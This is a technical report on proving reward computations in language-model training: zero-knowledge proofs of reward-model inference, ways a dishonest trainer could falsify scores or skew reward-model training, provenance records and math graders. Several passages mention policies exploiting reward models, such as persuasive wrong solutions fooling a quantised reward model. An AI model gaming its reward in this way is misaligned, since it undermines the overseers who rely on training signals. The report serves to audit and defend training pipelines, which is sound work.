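These times assume judges of Maverick's size, and they are too low for the longer texts. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text three times as long requires nine times as many comparisons. FlashProve also cannot currently handle texts over 1,024 tokens. A prover that processed the shared 1,000 tokens only once would cut the single-judge rubric from 15,000 tokens to 6,000. Using a smaller judge might save the most time, and the rubric study by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues suggests that doing so would make the policy only slightly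 worse.

In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) present their system as the first to efficiently prove all the tokens that a model generates for a prompt, a basic requirement for a generative judge. Averaging several judges also requires a commitment for each judge, a proof of the arithmetic, and a rule about which judges count. Without that rule, if three judges give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a trainer could drop the lowest score after seeing it and report an average of 0.6 instead of 0.47.

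### Judges that belong to another company

Many trainers get their scores from a commercial model through its maker's API. They don't have the model's weights, so they cannot commit to them or prove the inference without the maker's help.

The easiest way for the company running the judge to help is to digitally sign each verdict, which is also how a proof can cover human ratings. The trainer could then prove that it holds a signed verdict on the committed rollout and that the reward follows from it. But the proof would tie the verdict only to the company's key, not to the judge's weights, so the company could replace the model behind the same name in the middle of a training run without invalidating the proof.

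Signatures also do not stop the trainer from asking repeatedly and keeping the verdict it likes. The maker could refuse a second request about the same commitment, but the trainer could get around this by committing to the same rollout again with a fresh random value. It would work better for the maker to sign a running count with every verdict it gives the trainer. If the trainer then has to account for every number, an auditor can see gaps where verdicts were discarded.

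To prove which weights produced each verdict as well, the judge's maker would have to attach a proof of inference to it. Anthropic built FlashProve for this arrangement, with the trainer here as the customer. Proving would cost 70 to 95 times as much as running the model, and the maker would have to absorb that cost or pass it on in the price. The trainer would then have to wrap the maker's proof in one of its own, because an auditor would need to see the rollout to check the maker's proof directly.

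## What did a working proof system for reward models achieve?

Liao and colleagues built VRMaaS (verifiable reward-model-as-a-service) for the marketplace they describe, where workers may dispute the scores that set their pay. They ran it on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, using Skywork reward models that have about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and return a single number. In the settings they timed in full, proving one score took between 50 seconds and about three and a half minutes. VRMaaS uses mostly standard cryptography, with sumcheck for arithmetic and lookups for the remaining operations, and its main novelty is the statement it proves.

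### Tying a score to its request and model

To settle a dispute, a proof must cover the worker's own response and the promised model, so VRMaaS gives each scoring job a request identifier. The identifier is a hash of the service, the requester, digests of the prompt and response, a policy number and a random value that the requester uses only once. The auditor's package contains this identifier, the score, the commitment to the weights, and labels for the numerical configuration and verifier version. It also fixes the order of up to 32,768 operations, each a single step such as a matrix product or a table lookup.

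Each of these ties blocks a different way of cheating. The request identifier stops a provider from reusing an old proof or attaching one worker's score to another's response. The weight commitment stops it from running a cheaper model. The numerical configuration covers the rounding scales and lookup tables, which can change a score even if the weights stay the same. For that reason, Solberg (2026) warns in *Sable*, a prover for general language models, that the server must never supply these constants. Fixing the verifier version stops a provider from exploiting an older version if it turns out to have a bug. The order matters because a language model's layers contain matrices of the same shapes, so a provider could run layer 5 before layer 4 and still compute each individual product correctly.

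The prover feeds the identifiers and commitments into the hash that generates its random challenges. If someone later changes the request identifier, all the challenges change and the old answers no longer match them. The verifier must check both that a value belongs to the committed weights and that the computation used that same value. With only the first check, a provider could run a model that needs less compute and attach correct values from the committed model.

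The team tested what happens without these ties by trying eight attacks on an ordinary inference proof, using two toy networks with one and two layers. The proof correctly failed when they altered its bytes or the score. It still passed verification when they swapped the request identifier, the configuration, the model commitment, the verifier version or the order of operations, and when they replayed an old proof for a new request. A reduced version of VRMaaS rejected all eight attacks. The full system rejected 13 attacks at each of three sizes, the largest being the 8-billion-parameter model at 1,024 tokens, and accepted the genuine proof each time.

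The ordinary proof accepted the six swaps because its statement left out the swapped fields. The paper acknowledges that other proof systems could include them, so the contrast with VRMaaS is less dramatic than it sounds. The tests show that the checks in VRMaaS work against the attacks its designers thought of.

A training run also lacks a safeguard that the marketplace has, where a worker can hash their own response and compare the result with the identifier. The trainer both requests and provides the score, so it writes the identifier itself. The auditor would have to derive the expected identifier from the commitments $c_x$ and $c_y$ and the rollout's place in the run. This check could then catch a trainer that swapped two valid proofs within a group of answers.

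### What one score costs

The team used one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor a generation older than the H100, in a machine with a 192-core CPU. These are the times in seconds for the four settings with a complete measurement:

| Model and text length | Tying the proof to the weights | Proving the computation | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 256 tokens | 37.9 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 49.8 |
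| 1B, 1,024 tokens | 55.4 | 28.2 | 10.7 | 94.3 |
| 3B, 512 tokens | 94.3 | 14.2 | 14.4 | 122.9 |
| 8B, 512 tokens | 154.6 | 20.7 | 30.8 | 206.1 |

For the 8-billion model, three quarters of the time went on showing that the proof used the committed weights, and only a tenth on proving the computation. The reason lies in the type of commitment. VRMaaS treats the weights as coefficients of polynomials. To prove that a polynomial $f$ has the value $y$ at a point $z$, the prover computes

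$$q(X) = \frac{f(X) - y}{X - z}$$

and commits to $q$. The division leaves no remainder only if $y$ is right. Take $f(X) = 3 + 5X + 2X^2$ and $z = 4$. The true value is 55, and $f(X) - 55 = (X - 4)(2X + 13)$, so $q(X) = 2X + 13$. If the prover claimed 56, no polynomial $q$ would fit.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, $q$ has nearly 17 million coefficients, and the prover must combine each of them with a point on an elliptic curve. The point $z$ depends on the request, so the trainer cannot prepare $q$ in advance or reuse it. The time for the weight step therefore depends more on the size of the model than on the length of the text. When the texts given to the 1-billion-parameter model grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the weight step took about 1.5 times as long, while proving the computation took 4.2 times as long.

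Scoring several answers in one proof could reduce the time per score. If 16 answers shared one 155-second weight step, the time per score for the 8-billion-parameter model at 512 tokens would fall from 206 seconds to about 61. The prototype doesn't support this, and the weight step takes somewhat longer as the text grows, so 61 seconds is optimistic.

The system has become much faster. An earlier version took 5,542 seconds to prove one score from the 8-billion-parameter model at 1,024 tokens. The weight step has since fallen from 3,802 seconds to 198, although the two versions differ in what they prove and how the team ran them. The paper gives no current total at 1,024 tokens, but it would be at least 250 seconds if the other stages take at least as long as they do at 512 tokens.

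Other designs suggest that proving could be much faster. Solberg proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, using a newer graphics processor. That is about one-seventieth of the time per weight and token that VRMaaS needed for its 8-billion-parameter model. Sable commits to the weights with hashes instead of elliptic curves, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so the comparison overstates its advantage.

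Checking is fast by comparison. Auditors need between 1.94 and 5.11 seconds per score, depending mostly on the size of the model, so one worker could check roughly 700 to 1,850 scores an hour.

### How closely the proved score follows the original

Liao and colleagues gave the original and integer versions of each reward model 200 pairs of answers in each setting and counted how often the two preferred the same answer:

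| Reward model | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 98% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| 3B | 99% | 98% | 97.5% | 95% |
| 8B | 97.5% | 97.5% | 96% | 94% |

With only 200 pairs, small differences in agreement could be due to chance. The 12 reversals for the 8-billion-parameter model at 1,024 tokens are compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 10%. But agreement was lowest at the longest length for all three models, and the errors in the scores grew steadily with length. For the 8-billion model, the average error rose from 0.11 points at 128 tokens to 2.33 at 1,024, where one score in twenty was off by more than 7.3 points. The paper suggests accepting a configuration without a warning only if agreement is at least 97% and the average error is at most 0.5. None of the six settings at 512 or 1,024 tokens meets both conditions.

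Benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of such changes. The 1-billion-parameter model at 1,024 tokens had 13 reversals, yet its agreement with the benchmark's labels rose from 68.5% to 70%. The 8-billion-parameter model had 12 reversals and fell from 87% to 83%, which implies that about ten of them turned a right preference into a wrong one. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) stored the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Skywork model in 4 bits each, which changed 119 of 2,985 preferences. Sixty changes were for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

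Shewale and colleagues found that reversals fell with model size, from between 7% and 12% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to between 1.1% and 1.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. VRMaaS shows no such gain from size at 1,024 tokens. This may be because Shewale and colleagues rounded only the weights, while VRMaaS also rounds the values that pass between layers and replaces functions with tables. The two papers also used different benchmark pairs.

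Most reversals happen between answers with nearly equal scores. Shewale and colleagues model the change in the gap between two scores as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the original gap is $m$, the probability of a reversal is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, a gap of 0.5 reverses 31% of the time and a gap of 2 only about 2% of the time. The formula predicted somewhat too many reversals in all 30 settings they tested with scalar reward models, but it located them well, since at least 89% fell within two standard deviations of a tie. In VRMaaS, ten of the 12 reversals for the 8-billion model at 1,024 tokens also involved small gaps. The other two did not. In one of them, original scores of 29.00 and 30.50 became 37.82 and 35.62.

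### What a reversed pair does to training

Reversing the order of two nearly tied answers does little harm in a group of several answers. Suppose four rollouts score 4, 2.1, 2.0 and 0. GRPO gives the middle two weights of about 0.05 and −0.02, and swapping their scores only swaps those two small weights. The reward model's original preference between them may not have meant much either. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) treats telling good answers from bad ones and scoring equally good answers equally as separate abilities of a reward model, and proposes grouping scores into regions of equal value. A proof could include such rounding with little extra computation, but a score close to the edge of a region could still fall on either side.

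A large error, however, can turn the worst answer in a group into the best. This happens if the pair that moved from 29.00 and 30.50 to 37.82 and 35.62 is grouped with two other answers whose scores stay at 31.5 and 33. The first answer's weight changes from −1.37, the lowest of the four, to +1.38, the highest. An auditor who wants to know whether quantisation matters for training should therefore look at the size of the errors as well as the number of reversals.

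Benchmark pairs may also understate how often reversals would occur in training, where a reward model scores the policy's own rollouts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when these rollouts differ from the benchmark's answers. One policy's answers to the same prompt are likely to be closer in quality than a benchmark's good and bad answers. Shewale and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 sampled solutions to mathematics problems. The 4-bit version of the model whose accuracy had barely moved chose a different solution on 50.3% of the problems, or 34.5% leaving aside ties for first place. Choosing among 64 solutions gives many more chances for a change than comparing two, and the final answer differed on only 4.5% of the problems, so most changes were between solutions that reached the same answer.

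As with right-or-wrong rewards, training tolerates some random error in graded scores. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) added normally distributed noise to rewards in a training method other than GRPO. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worsened results only slightly, and results declined gradually, without collapsing, as the standard deviation rose to 1.0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adjusts training to correct for noise in right-or-wrong rewards that flip at known or estimated rates.

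An integer network makes the same mistake every time it sees the same text, so a policy could learn to exploit that mistake. Shewale and colleagues tested something close to this with wrong solutions that another model had written to be persuasive. These solutions fooled their 0.6-billion-parameter reward model on 5.9% of problems before plain 4-bit rounding and on 10.5% afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no clear change, and one other rounding method made a second family of models harder to fool.

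If the trainer uses the integer network's score as the reward, the proof covers the same score that training uses. VRMaaS already does this for its customers, whose packages contain the integer score. A reversed pair then matters only for the reward model's quality, which the trainer should check by testing the integer version on the policy's own rollouts.

This remedy needs a fast integer network, because the policy cannot be updated until the rewards arrive. VRMaaS takes 11.1 seconds to run its 8-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. At that speed, computing the 512 rewards of one DeepSeek-R1 training step would take a single A100 95 minutes, before any proving. Solberg's integer engine, built for everyday use, is far faster, processing 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model in roughly two seconds. Two of the integer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on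 tests of knowledge and school mathematics, which suggests that the loss of accuracy can be modest.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that an integer model is not the one providers run. Its system keeps the floating-point network unchanged and checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation, allowing for rounding. By default, it may accept a run in which operations that take up almost half of the compute are wrong. That may be enough to catch a provider that runs a cheaper model throughout, but it offers little protection against a trainer who wants to falsify a reward, because the trainer needs to alter only the final multiplication, a tiny part of the computation.

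### What a dishonest trainer could still do

The most serious gap in VRMaaS is that it does not prove where its input came from. A language model splits text into tokens and replaces each token with a row of numbers from an embedding table. VRMaaS takes these rows as its input. The request identifier includes a digest of the response, but the proof does not connect the digest to the rows.

A trainer could therefore put the digest of a bad rollout in the identifier, feed in the rows of a good one and get a valid proof of a high score. It might not need a good rollout, since it could search for rows that correspond to no text but give the score it wants. The trainer also supplies the position of the last token, where the model outputs its score, and the mask that makes the network skip certain tokens, so it could score only a favorable part of the rollout. The team's tests with a false response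 digest don't cover the substitution of rows, because there the digest is correct but the rows don't match it.

To close the gap, the trainer would have to prove that each embedding row belongs to the committed token. Wang's framework publishes a hash for every row of the embedding table and proves that the rows used match those hashes. This works if the auditor may see the tokens. If the rollouts are hidden, the proof must also include the lookup from token to row and a check that the last position and the mask follow from the number of tokens.

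Tokenisation is harder to prove, but a trainer may not need to prove it. In Solberg's system, the verifier tokenises the text, so it must see the text. Song's specification includes tokenisation in the statement to be proved. When the policy and the reward model share a vocabulary, a simpler option is for $c_y$ to commit directly to the tokens the policy generates.

A trainer could also cheat through the weight commitments, which depend on a public list of elliptic-curve points. Whoever computes the list uses a secret number and must then destroy it, because a trainer who kept that number could open its commitment to any weights. If several independent parties generate the list together, forgery requires all of them to collude. Hash-based commitments, as in Sable and FlashProve, need no secret number.

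VRMaaS can also produce a 164-byte proof for a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can release payments. Checking this short proof costs about 217,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum-style blockchains charge for computation. But the short proof covers only some of the checks and does not establish that the full proof is valid, so a contract that relied on it alone could pay for a false score. An auditor of a training run can avoid this problem by checking the full package. To give the contract the same assurance, the short proof would have to cover every check the full verifier performs. Liao and colleagues sketch an extension that would tie the short proof to the full package, but an auditor would still have to do the complete check.

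The remaining gap threatens the secrecy of the trainer's weights, not the correctness of the score. For each score, the auditor sees values of the weight polynomials at random points, and each value gives one equation about the weights. Recovering a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take nearly 17 million such equations, but the last column of weights, which turns the final vector into a score, may have only 4,096 entries. If every score revealed one new equation about that column, an auditor who checked all 512 rewards in each step could work it out after eight steps.

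Sable leaks the model's weights faster. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight. A trainer proving 512 rewards a step would reach that number in about 37 steps, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. A commitment that hides the opened values would prevent the leak. Song's design checks these values inside another zero-knowledge proof, so the auditor never sees them, however many scores the trainer proves.

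## How can a trainer show where its reward model came from?

A perfect proof of inference shows which committed weights produced a score, but not how the trainer made those weights. A trainer that wants its policy to recommend one company's products could train a reward model to add two points to any answer naming the company, commit to the weights, and give an auditor a valid proof of every score. Liao and colleagues explicitly do not claim that VRMaaS proves a reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. To rule out this kind of manipulation, an auditor needs a provenance record, meaning evidence of the data, starting weights and procedure used to make the reward model.

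### Learning from pairs

Developers usually train a scalar reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this as the standard method and names its objective, Bradley–Terry, after the two statisticians behind it. The network scores both answers, and training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

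The function $\sigma$ turns the gap $d$ between the scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better. If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7, the gap is 0.5, the probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Training then widens the gap, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ has size $1 - \sigma(d)$, here 0.38.

If someone swaps the labels on this pair, the gap becomes −0.5, the loss rises to 0.97, and the force rises to 0.62 and points in the wrong direction. When the model already ranks a pair correctly, a false label moves it more than a true one, and the difference grows with the model's confidence. At a gap of 2, a true label exerts a force of 0.12 and a false one exerts 0.88, so a trainer who wants to skew a reward model may not need many false labels.

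The order of the training pairs also affects the reward model. Suppose a toy model has a single weight $w$ and scores an answer as $w$ times its length. It trains on two pairs, starting from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 1. The better answer is one unit longer in one pair and one unit shorter in the other. Training on the longer-is-better pair first raises $w$ to 0.5, and the other pair then lowers it to −0.12. In the opposite order, $w$ ends at +0.12. The final model therefore scores short answers or long answers higher depending on which pair came last. Real learning rates are far smaller and the effect is weaker, but a trainer can try many orders and keep the result it likes.

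### What the record has to fix

Each item that the record leaves open gives the trainer a way to steer the result:

| Item | What a trainer could do if it were open |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Start from a model that already favours certain answers |
| Comparison pairs and labels | Add, drop or relabel pairs after seeing their effect |
| Order of the pairs | Put the most useful pairs last |
| Loss | Count some pairs more heavily than others |
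| Optimiser settings | Raise the learning rate for selected batches |
| Random seeds | Train 20 models and keep the favourite |
| Final weights | Score the rollouts with a different model |

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, offer a good template. Their system, VFT, is for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, but most of the format carries over. Before training, the trainer publishes digests of the starting weights, the dataset and a manifest. The manifest lists the data sources and licences, the version of the preprocessing code, the method of drawing batches, the optimiser settings and the permitted rounding errors. Each training step then extends a chain of hashes,

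$$h_{t+1} = H\big(h_t \,\|\, H(\Delta_t) \,\|\, \eta_t \,\|\, m_t\big),$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the change to the weights, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $m_t$ identifies the step and its batch. If the trainer later removes or reorders a step, every digest after it changes.

The dataset digest is the root of a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes every example, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. To show that a particular comparison pair belongs to a set of 60,000, the trainer needs only 16 hashes. For a reward model, each leaf would contain the prompt, both answers, the label and the rater's identity. With VFT, the trainer can also prove that it kept to quotas, such as a limit of 5% on medical examples. A reward model's trainer could use the same method to prove that no rater gave more than a set number of labels.

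For a reward model, the record must also include the seed for the column of weights that produces the score, because that column often starts out as random numbers. It must also include how the trainer rounded the final weights to get the integers behind $c_f$.

A trainer that commits to a seed in advance can still open 20 records with different seeds and complete only the one it likes. As with a generative judge's verdicts, the auditor can make this harder by contributing to the seed and counting every record the trainer opens.

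### Logs and re-running

The easiest way to support a record is to sign and timestamp it. This shows that the trainer has not changed the record since, but the record may have been false from the start, because a trainer can log one dataset and train on another. Testing the finished model is unlikely to show whether the record is true. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests cannot reliably determine whether a given example was in the training data.

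Trusted hardware makes a log harder to fake. A processor with a sealed area can sign a statement of which code it is running. VFT offers this as an option, which added 3% to 6% to the running time. It covers the settings in the manifest and the code that draws the batches, but the gradients stay outside the sealed area. Xia and colleagues point out that the auditor also has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the sealed area.

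An auditor can check the training itself by re-running part of it. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, say every 100 steps. The auditor loads one of these checkpoints, repeats the next 100 steps with the committed pairs in the committed order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Floating-point rounding may make the two differ slightly, so the auditor needs a tolerance. But the trainer can then make deliberate changes small enough to fall within it, and these can add up over many intervals. Software that fixes the order of every operation removes the need for a tolerance.

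The drawback of exact re-running is that the trainer has to reveal the weights and the comparison pairs to the auditor. In a variant that Xia and colleagues describe, several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. This works if at least one provider is honest, but several outsiders then see the data. If the auditor is allowed to see everything, exact re-running is probably the best choice, since it takes no more computation than the original fine-tune and needs no cryptographic proof.

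### Proofs that leave out the training

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to tie a model to an approved dataset without proving any training steps. An authority such as a hospital signs a digest and a description of its dataset. The provider fine-tunes a model and subtracts the old weights from the new ones, which gives a list of differences $\Delta W$ for each layer. It then computes

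$$B = \langle \Delta W, v \rangle,$$

which means multiplying each difference by the matching entry of a vector $v$ and adding up the results. The vector comes from hashing random values that the provider used in its commitments. The proof establishes that the signature is valid and that the provider computed the differences and $B$ correctly.

None of these checks involves a training example. If $\Delta W = (2, -1, 3)$ and $v = (4, 5, 1)$, then $B = 8 - 5 + 3 = 6$. A provider that trained on entirely different data and got $\Delta W = (7, 0, 2)$ would compute $B = 30$, and its proof would pass too. The equations show only that the provider holds a signed description of a dataset and knows how its model differs from the original. They do not support the description by Namazi and colleagues of the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure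 to the claimed data. As evidence about training, the proof is little better than a signed log and weaker than re-running the training.

*zkLLMPoT* tests a finished model and does not cover training, although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training". The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer cannot adapt the model to the test. An auditor of a reward model could supply 200 comparison pairs and ask for a proof of the average loss. At the published 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, proofs for the 400 answers would take about 15 hours on one A100.

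Such a test would detect a reward model trained on thousands of swapped labels, but it would miss the one that favours a certain company unless the auditor's pairs happened to mention that company. The paper warns against treating its certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

### Proving every update

The strongest support is a proof of each training step. A step begins with a forward pass, which is the same computation as scoring. The backward pass then works out how the loss would change with each weight. For a layer that computes $Y = XW$, it takes the gradient $G_Y$ of the loss with respect to $Y$ and computes two more matrix products:

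$$G_X = G_Y W^{\top}, \qquad G_W = X^{\top} G_Y.$$

Sumcheck works for these as it does for the forward pass, and lookup tables supply the derivatives of the activation functions. Finally, the prover shows that the optimiser applied $G_W$ correctly to the weights.

Proving all this for every weight takes a lot of computation. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds per training step for an image classifier with only 10 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT*. Newer systems reduce the work with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the thin matrices together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. The prover no longer needs $G_W$ for the frozen matrix, but it still needs $G_X$ to carry the gradient back to earlier layers.

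*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), now called VeriLoRA, was the first system to prove LoRA steps for large language models. It proved the forward pass, the backward pass and the update in training models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary web text. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Proving one step on the smallest model takes about 2.6 terabytes of graphics memory in total, so the prover handles one layer at a time. The proofs begin after the trainer has drawn its batch, so they do not show that the trainer followed the declared order.

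VFT does cover the batches. In its public mode, the auditor works out from a seed which examples belong to each step. In its private mode, the trainer proves that hidden examples belong to the committed dataset, which adds about 6% to the proving time. VFT also proves the running averages that the AdamW optimiser keeps between steps. It then merges the step proofs in pairs until one 4.1 MB proof remains, which takes 0.18 seconds to check. When the team changed the learning rate or an optimiser constant during a run, the proofs failed, as they should.

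VFT's rounding tolerance looks much too loose to stop a hostile trainer. By default it allows an error of 0.003 in softmax, the function that converts attention scores into proportions, and its acceptance rule adds this to the permitted error in every updated weight. AdamW typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, and Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.00005. At that rate, the permitted error would be 60 times as large as the update. If the software follows the rule as written, a trainer could push the weights in any direction and still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the rules for rounding and approximation should leave only one acceptable result for each step.

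The four systems compare as follows:

| System | What it proves | What it leaves to trust | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKPROV | A signed dataset description and correct weight differences | The authority, and the link between data and weights | 8B | 0.8–1.5 s per proof, on a laptop |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's result on the auditor's texts | The whole training history | 1.1B–13B | 41–131 s per 512-token text, on one A100 |
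| zkLoRA | Forward pass, backward pass and update | The choice of batches | 3B–13B | 122–249 s per step, plus 156–554 s for commitments, on one A100 |
| VFT | The same, plus batches and optimiser settings | The public starting model and the error limits | Not reported | 17–31 s per step, on two to four 80 GB processors |

Some of these times are questionable. Namazi and colleagues report the same three times for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, and elsewhere they list a proving time of 122 seconds. The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate measurements on made-up numbers, and they leave out some operations.

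None of the four papers reports a test on a reward model. Akgül and colleagues come closest, briefly suggesting that VFT's loss be replaced with one for preferred and rejected answers, as in methods that train a policy directly on pairs. Adapting a step proof to reward models looks fairly simple. The prover would run two forward passes with the same weights, look up $\sigma(d)$ in a table, and send gradients of $-(1 - \sigma(d))$ and $+(1 - \sigma(d))$ back through the chosen and rejected answers.

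### The cost for 60,000 pairs

Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter reward model with LoRA on 60,000 comparison pairs, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used, takes 938 steps if each pair is used once in batches of 64. At zkLoRA's 122 seconds per step, the total would be about 32 hours. The real figure would be far higher, because each step in the zkLoRA experiment contained a single text, while a batch of 64 pairs contains 128.

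The proofs therefore have to cover 120,000 texts. At 122 seconds per text, proving them takes 169 days on one A100. Commitments to the intermediate values take another 156 seconds per text, which brings the total to about 386 days, or 9,300 processor-hours. The slowest 13-billion-parameter model the team tested would need about three years. These estimates assume the answers are about as long as the texts in the experiment. The trainer can save the model's state at each step and prove the steps in parallel, so 100 processors could finish the 3-billion-parameter case in about four days.

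Larger batches might reduce the overhead, much as sharing one weight step would in VRMaaS. Xia and colleagues found that the work of opening the commitments to the frozen weights stays nearly constant as the input grows from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values increases.

The VFT figures give a much lower estimate. Akgül and colleagues report a batch size of 64 examples, so 120,000 texts would take 1,875 steps. At 16.8 seconds per step, the proofs would take less than nine hours on two to four processors, which is several hundred times less processor time than with zkLoRA. But proving 64 texts of 2,048 tokens in 16.8 seconds means proving about 7,800 tokens per second. Even divided among four processors, that is about 18 times FlashProve's speed, and FlashProve proves only a forward pass. A very small model could explain the difference, but Akgül and colleagues don't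 give the model's size. They also describe an epoch, one pass through the data, as 10,000 steps, but their 200,000 main training examples would make only 3,125 batches of 64. The step proofs may therefore have covered fewer examples than the stated batch size suggests, so the zkLoRA estimate is safer for planning.

A trainer does this work once for each reward model. With 512 rollouts per step, a policy's training run produces about 120,000 scores in 235 steps, so proving the scores could easily take more work. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of LoRA's thin matrices would take much more work, and Akgül and colleagues do not claim that VFT is ready for it.

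### The models behind the reward model

Even a fully proved fine-tune starts from weights produced by earlier training. Suppose a policy and its reward model both start from the same base model, and another language model, the judge, labels the comparison pairs. The judge also started from the base model, and its developer trained it with an older reward model that had been trained on human ratings. The new reward model's record would have to refer to the records of the base model and the judge, and the judge's record would have to refer to that of the older reward model. The base model needs only one record, however many models are trained from it. These references cannot form a loop, because a record can only contain digests that already exist.

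A reward model and a policy fine-tuned from the same base model can share its flaws. If the base model has learned to associate some odd phrase with good answers, the reward model may reward the phrase and the policy may readily produce it, and the records of both fine-tunes would show nothing wrong.

When a model supplies the labels, the trainer can prove each label the same way it would prove a generative judge's score. At the earlier estimate of 27 seconds per judgement, proving 60,000 labels would take about 450 hours on an H100. That is about a twentieth of the processor time estimated for proving the fine-tune, though longer texts would take longer to prove. The record must also fix the rule for discarding labels.

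A trainer may also retrain its reward model during the run. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* notes that policies learn to exploit scalar reward models, especially when their answers differ from those the reward model was trained on. Retraining on comparisons between the policy's latest answers can help. Each new version needs its own record and commitment, published before the policy generates the answers that version will score. The trainer must also fix the rule for switching versions in advance, for example a new version every 200 steps. If two versions were valid at once, the trainer could score each rollout with both and keep the score it preferred.

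Retraining also makes the policy part of the reward model's history, since the policy wrote the answers in the new pairs. The auditor can often treat those answers as ordinary text without tracing them back to the policy, because what the reward model learns depends on the answers and labels, not on which model wrote the answers. But the trainer must still show how it selected the answers.

The chain has to stop somewhere, and the auditor has to trust whatever came before that point. VFT stops at a public starting model. If another organisation released that model before the trainer began its project, the trainer is unlikely to have planted anything in it, although the trainer may have picked it for a known bias. If the chain stops at one of the trainer's own older models, the auditor has to trust the trainer about everything that happened before it committed to that model. A chain that went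 back to random weights from a public seed would remove the need to trust a starting model, but the trainer would then have to prove pre-training as well. The plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues for doing so is still a proposal.

For human labels, the chain ends at the raters' signatures. These show who approved each label, but no proof can show that the raters judged honestly or wisely.

The shortest practical chain uses a public base model from another organisation and signed human labels, with no retraining of the reward model during the run. The trainer then has to prove only one fine-tune, but it cannot use its own best base model or correct the reward model when the policy starts to exploit it.

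## What do the programs that compute rewards do?

A checker has no training history, so its record can be much shorter than a reward model's. The record consists of the program, the software it runs on and the hidden data it uses. It is harder to express the checker as a fixed function $f$ that always gives the same reward for the same rollout. Math graders and formal proof checkers come close to this. Programs that test an agent's work on a whole computer often do not, because their results can depend on the clock, the network and other processes on the machine.

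### Math graders

In *AM-Thinking-v1*, Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a typical grader to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The grader took the contents of the last box in the policy's answer and passed them, along with the reference answer, to Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face.

Suppose the reference answer is 0.5 and the policy's box contains `\frac{1}{2}`, which is one half in the typesetting language LaTeX. According to the library's documentation, reproduced by the software index ecosyste.ms, the library first removes units and stray formatting and repairs malformed fractions. A parser then turns the text into an expression for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Here the expression is 1 divided by 2.

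The library then rounds both values to a set number of decimal places and compares them. The default is six places in CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier*, a wrapper for Math-Verify. Both values round to 0.500000, so the reward is 1. Answers that contain variables need a symbolic comparison. For example, SymPy has to determine that $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ are equal for every value of $x$.

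The reference answer is the only data that must stay hidden from the policy. This kind of grader needs well under a gigabyte of memory. Most comparisons finish quickly, but some symbolic ones take a long time, so graders set a time limit. The default is 5 seconds in *MathRubric*, another wrapper for Math-Verify, and 30 seconds in CAMEL-AI's wrapper. A correct answer that takes 8 seconds to compare could therefore pass with CAMEL-AI's wrapper and fail with MathRubric.

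Naming the library does not fully specify the reward function. The piwheels package listing *math-verify* (2026) shows 17 releases between January 2025 and January 2026. The parser is a separate package, *latex2sympy2-extended 1.11.0* (Kydlíček, 2026), which requires Python 3.10 or later. A tool called ANTLR generates the parser from a grammar, and the parser needs ANTLR's own software to run. Xin (2026) fixed the version of that software for the audit of math graders in *Where the Verifier Fails* because the graders' behaviour varied between versions.

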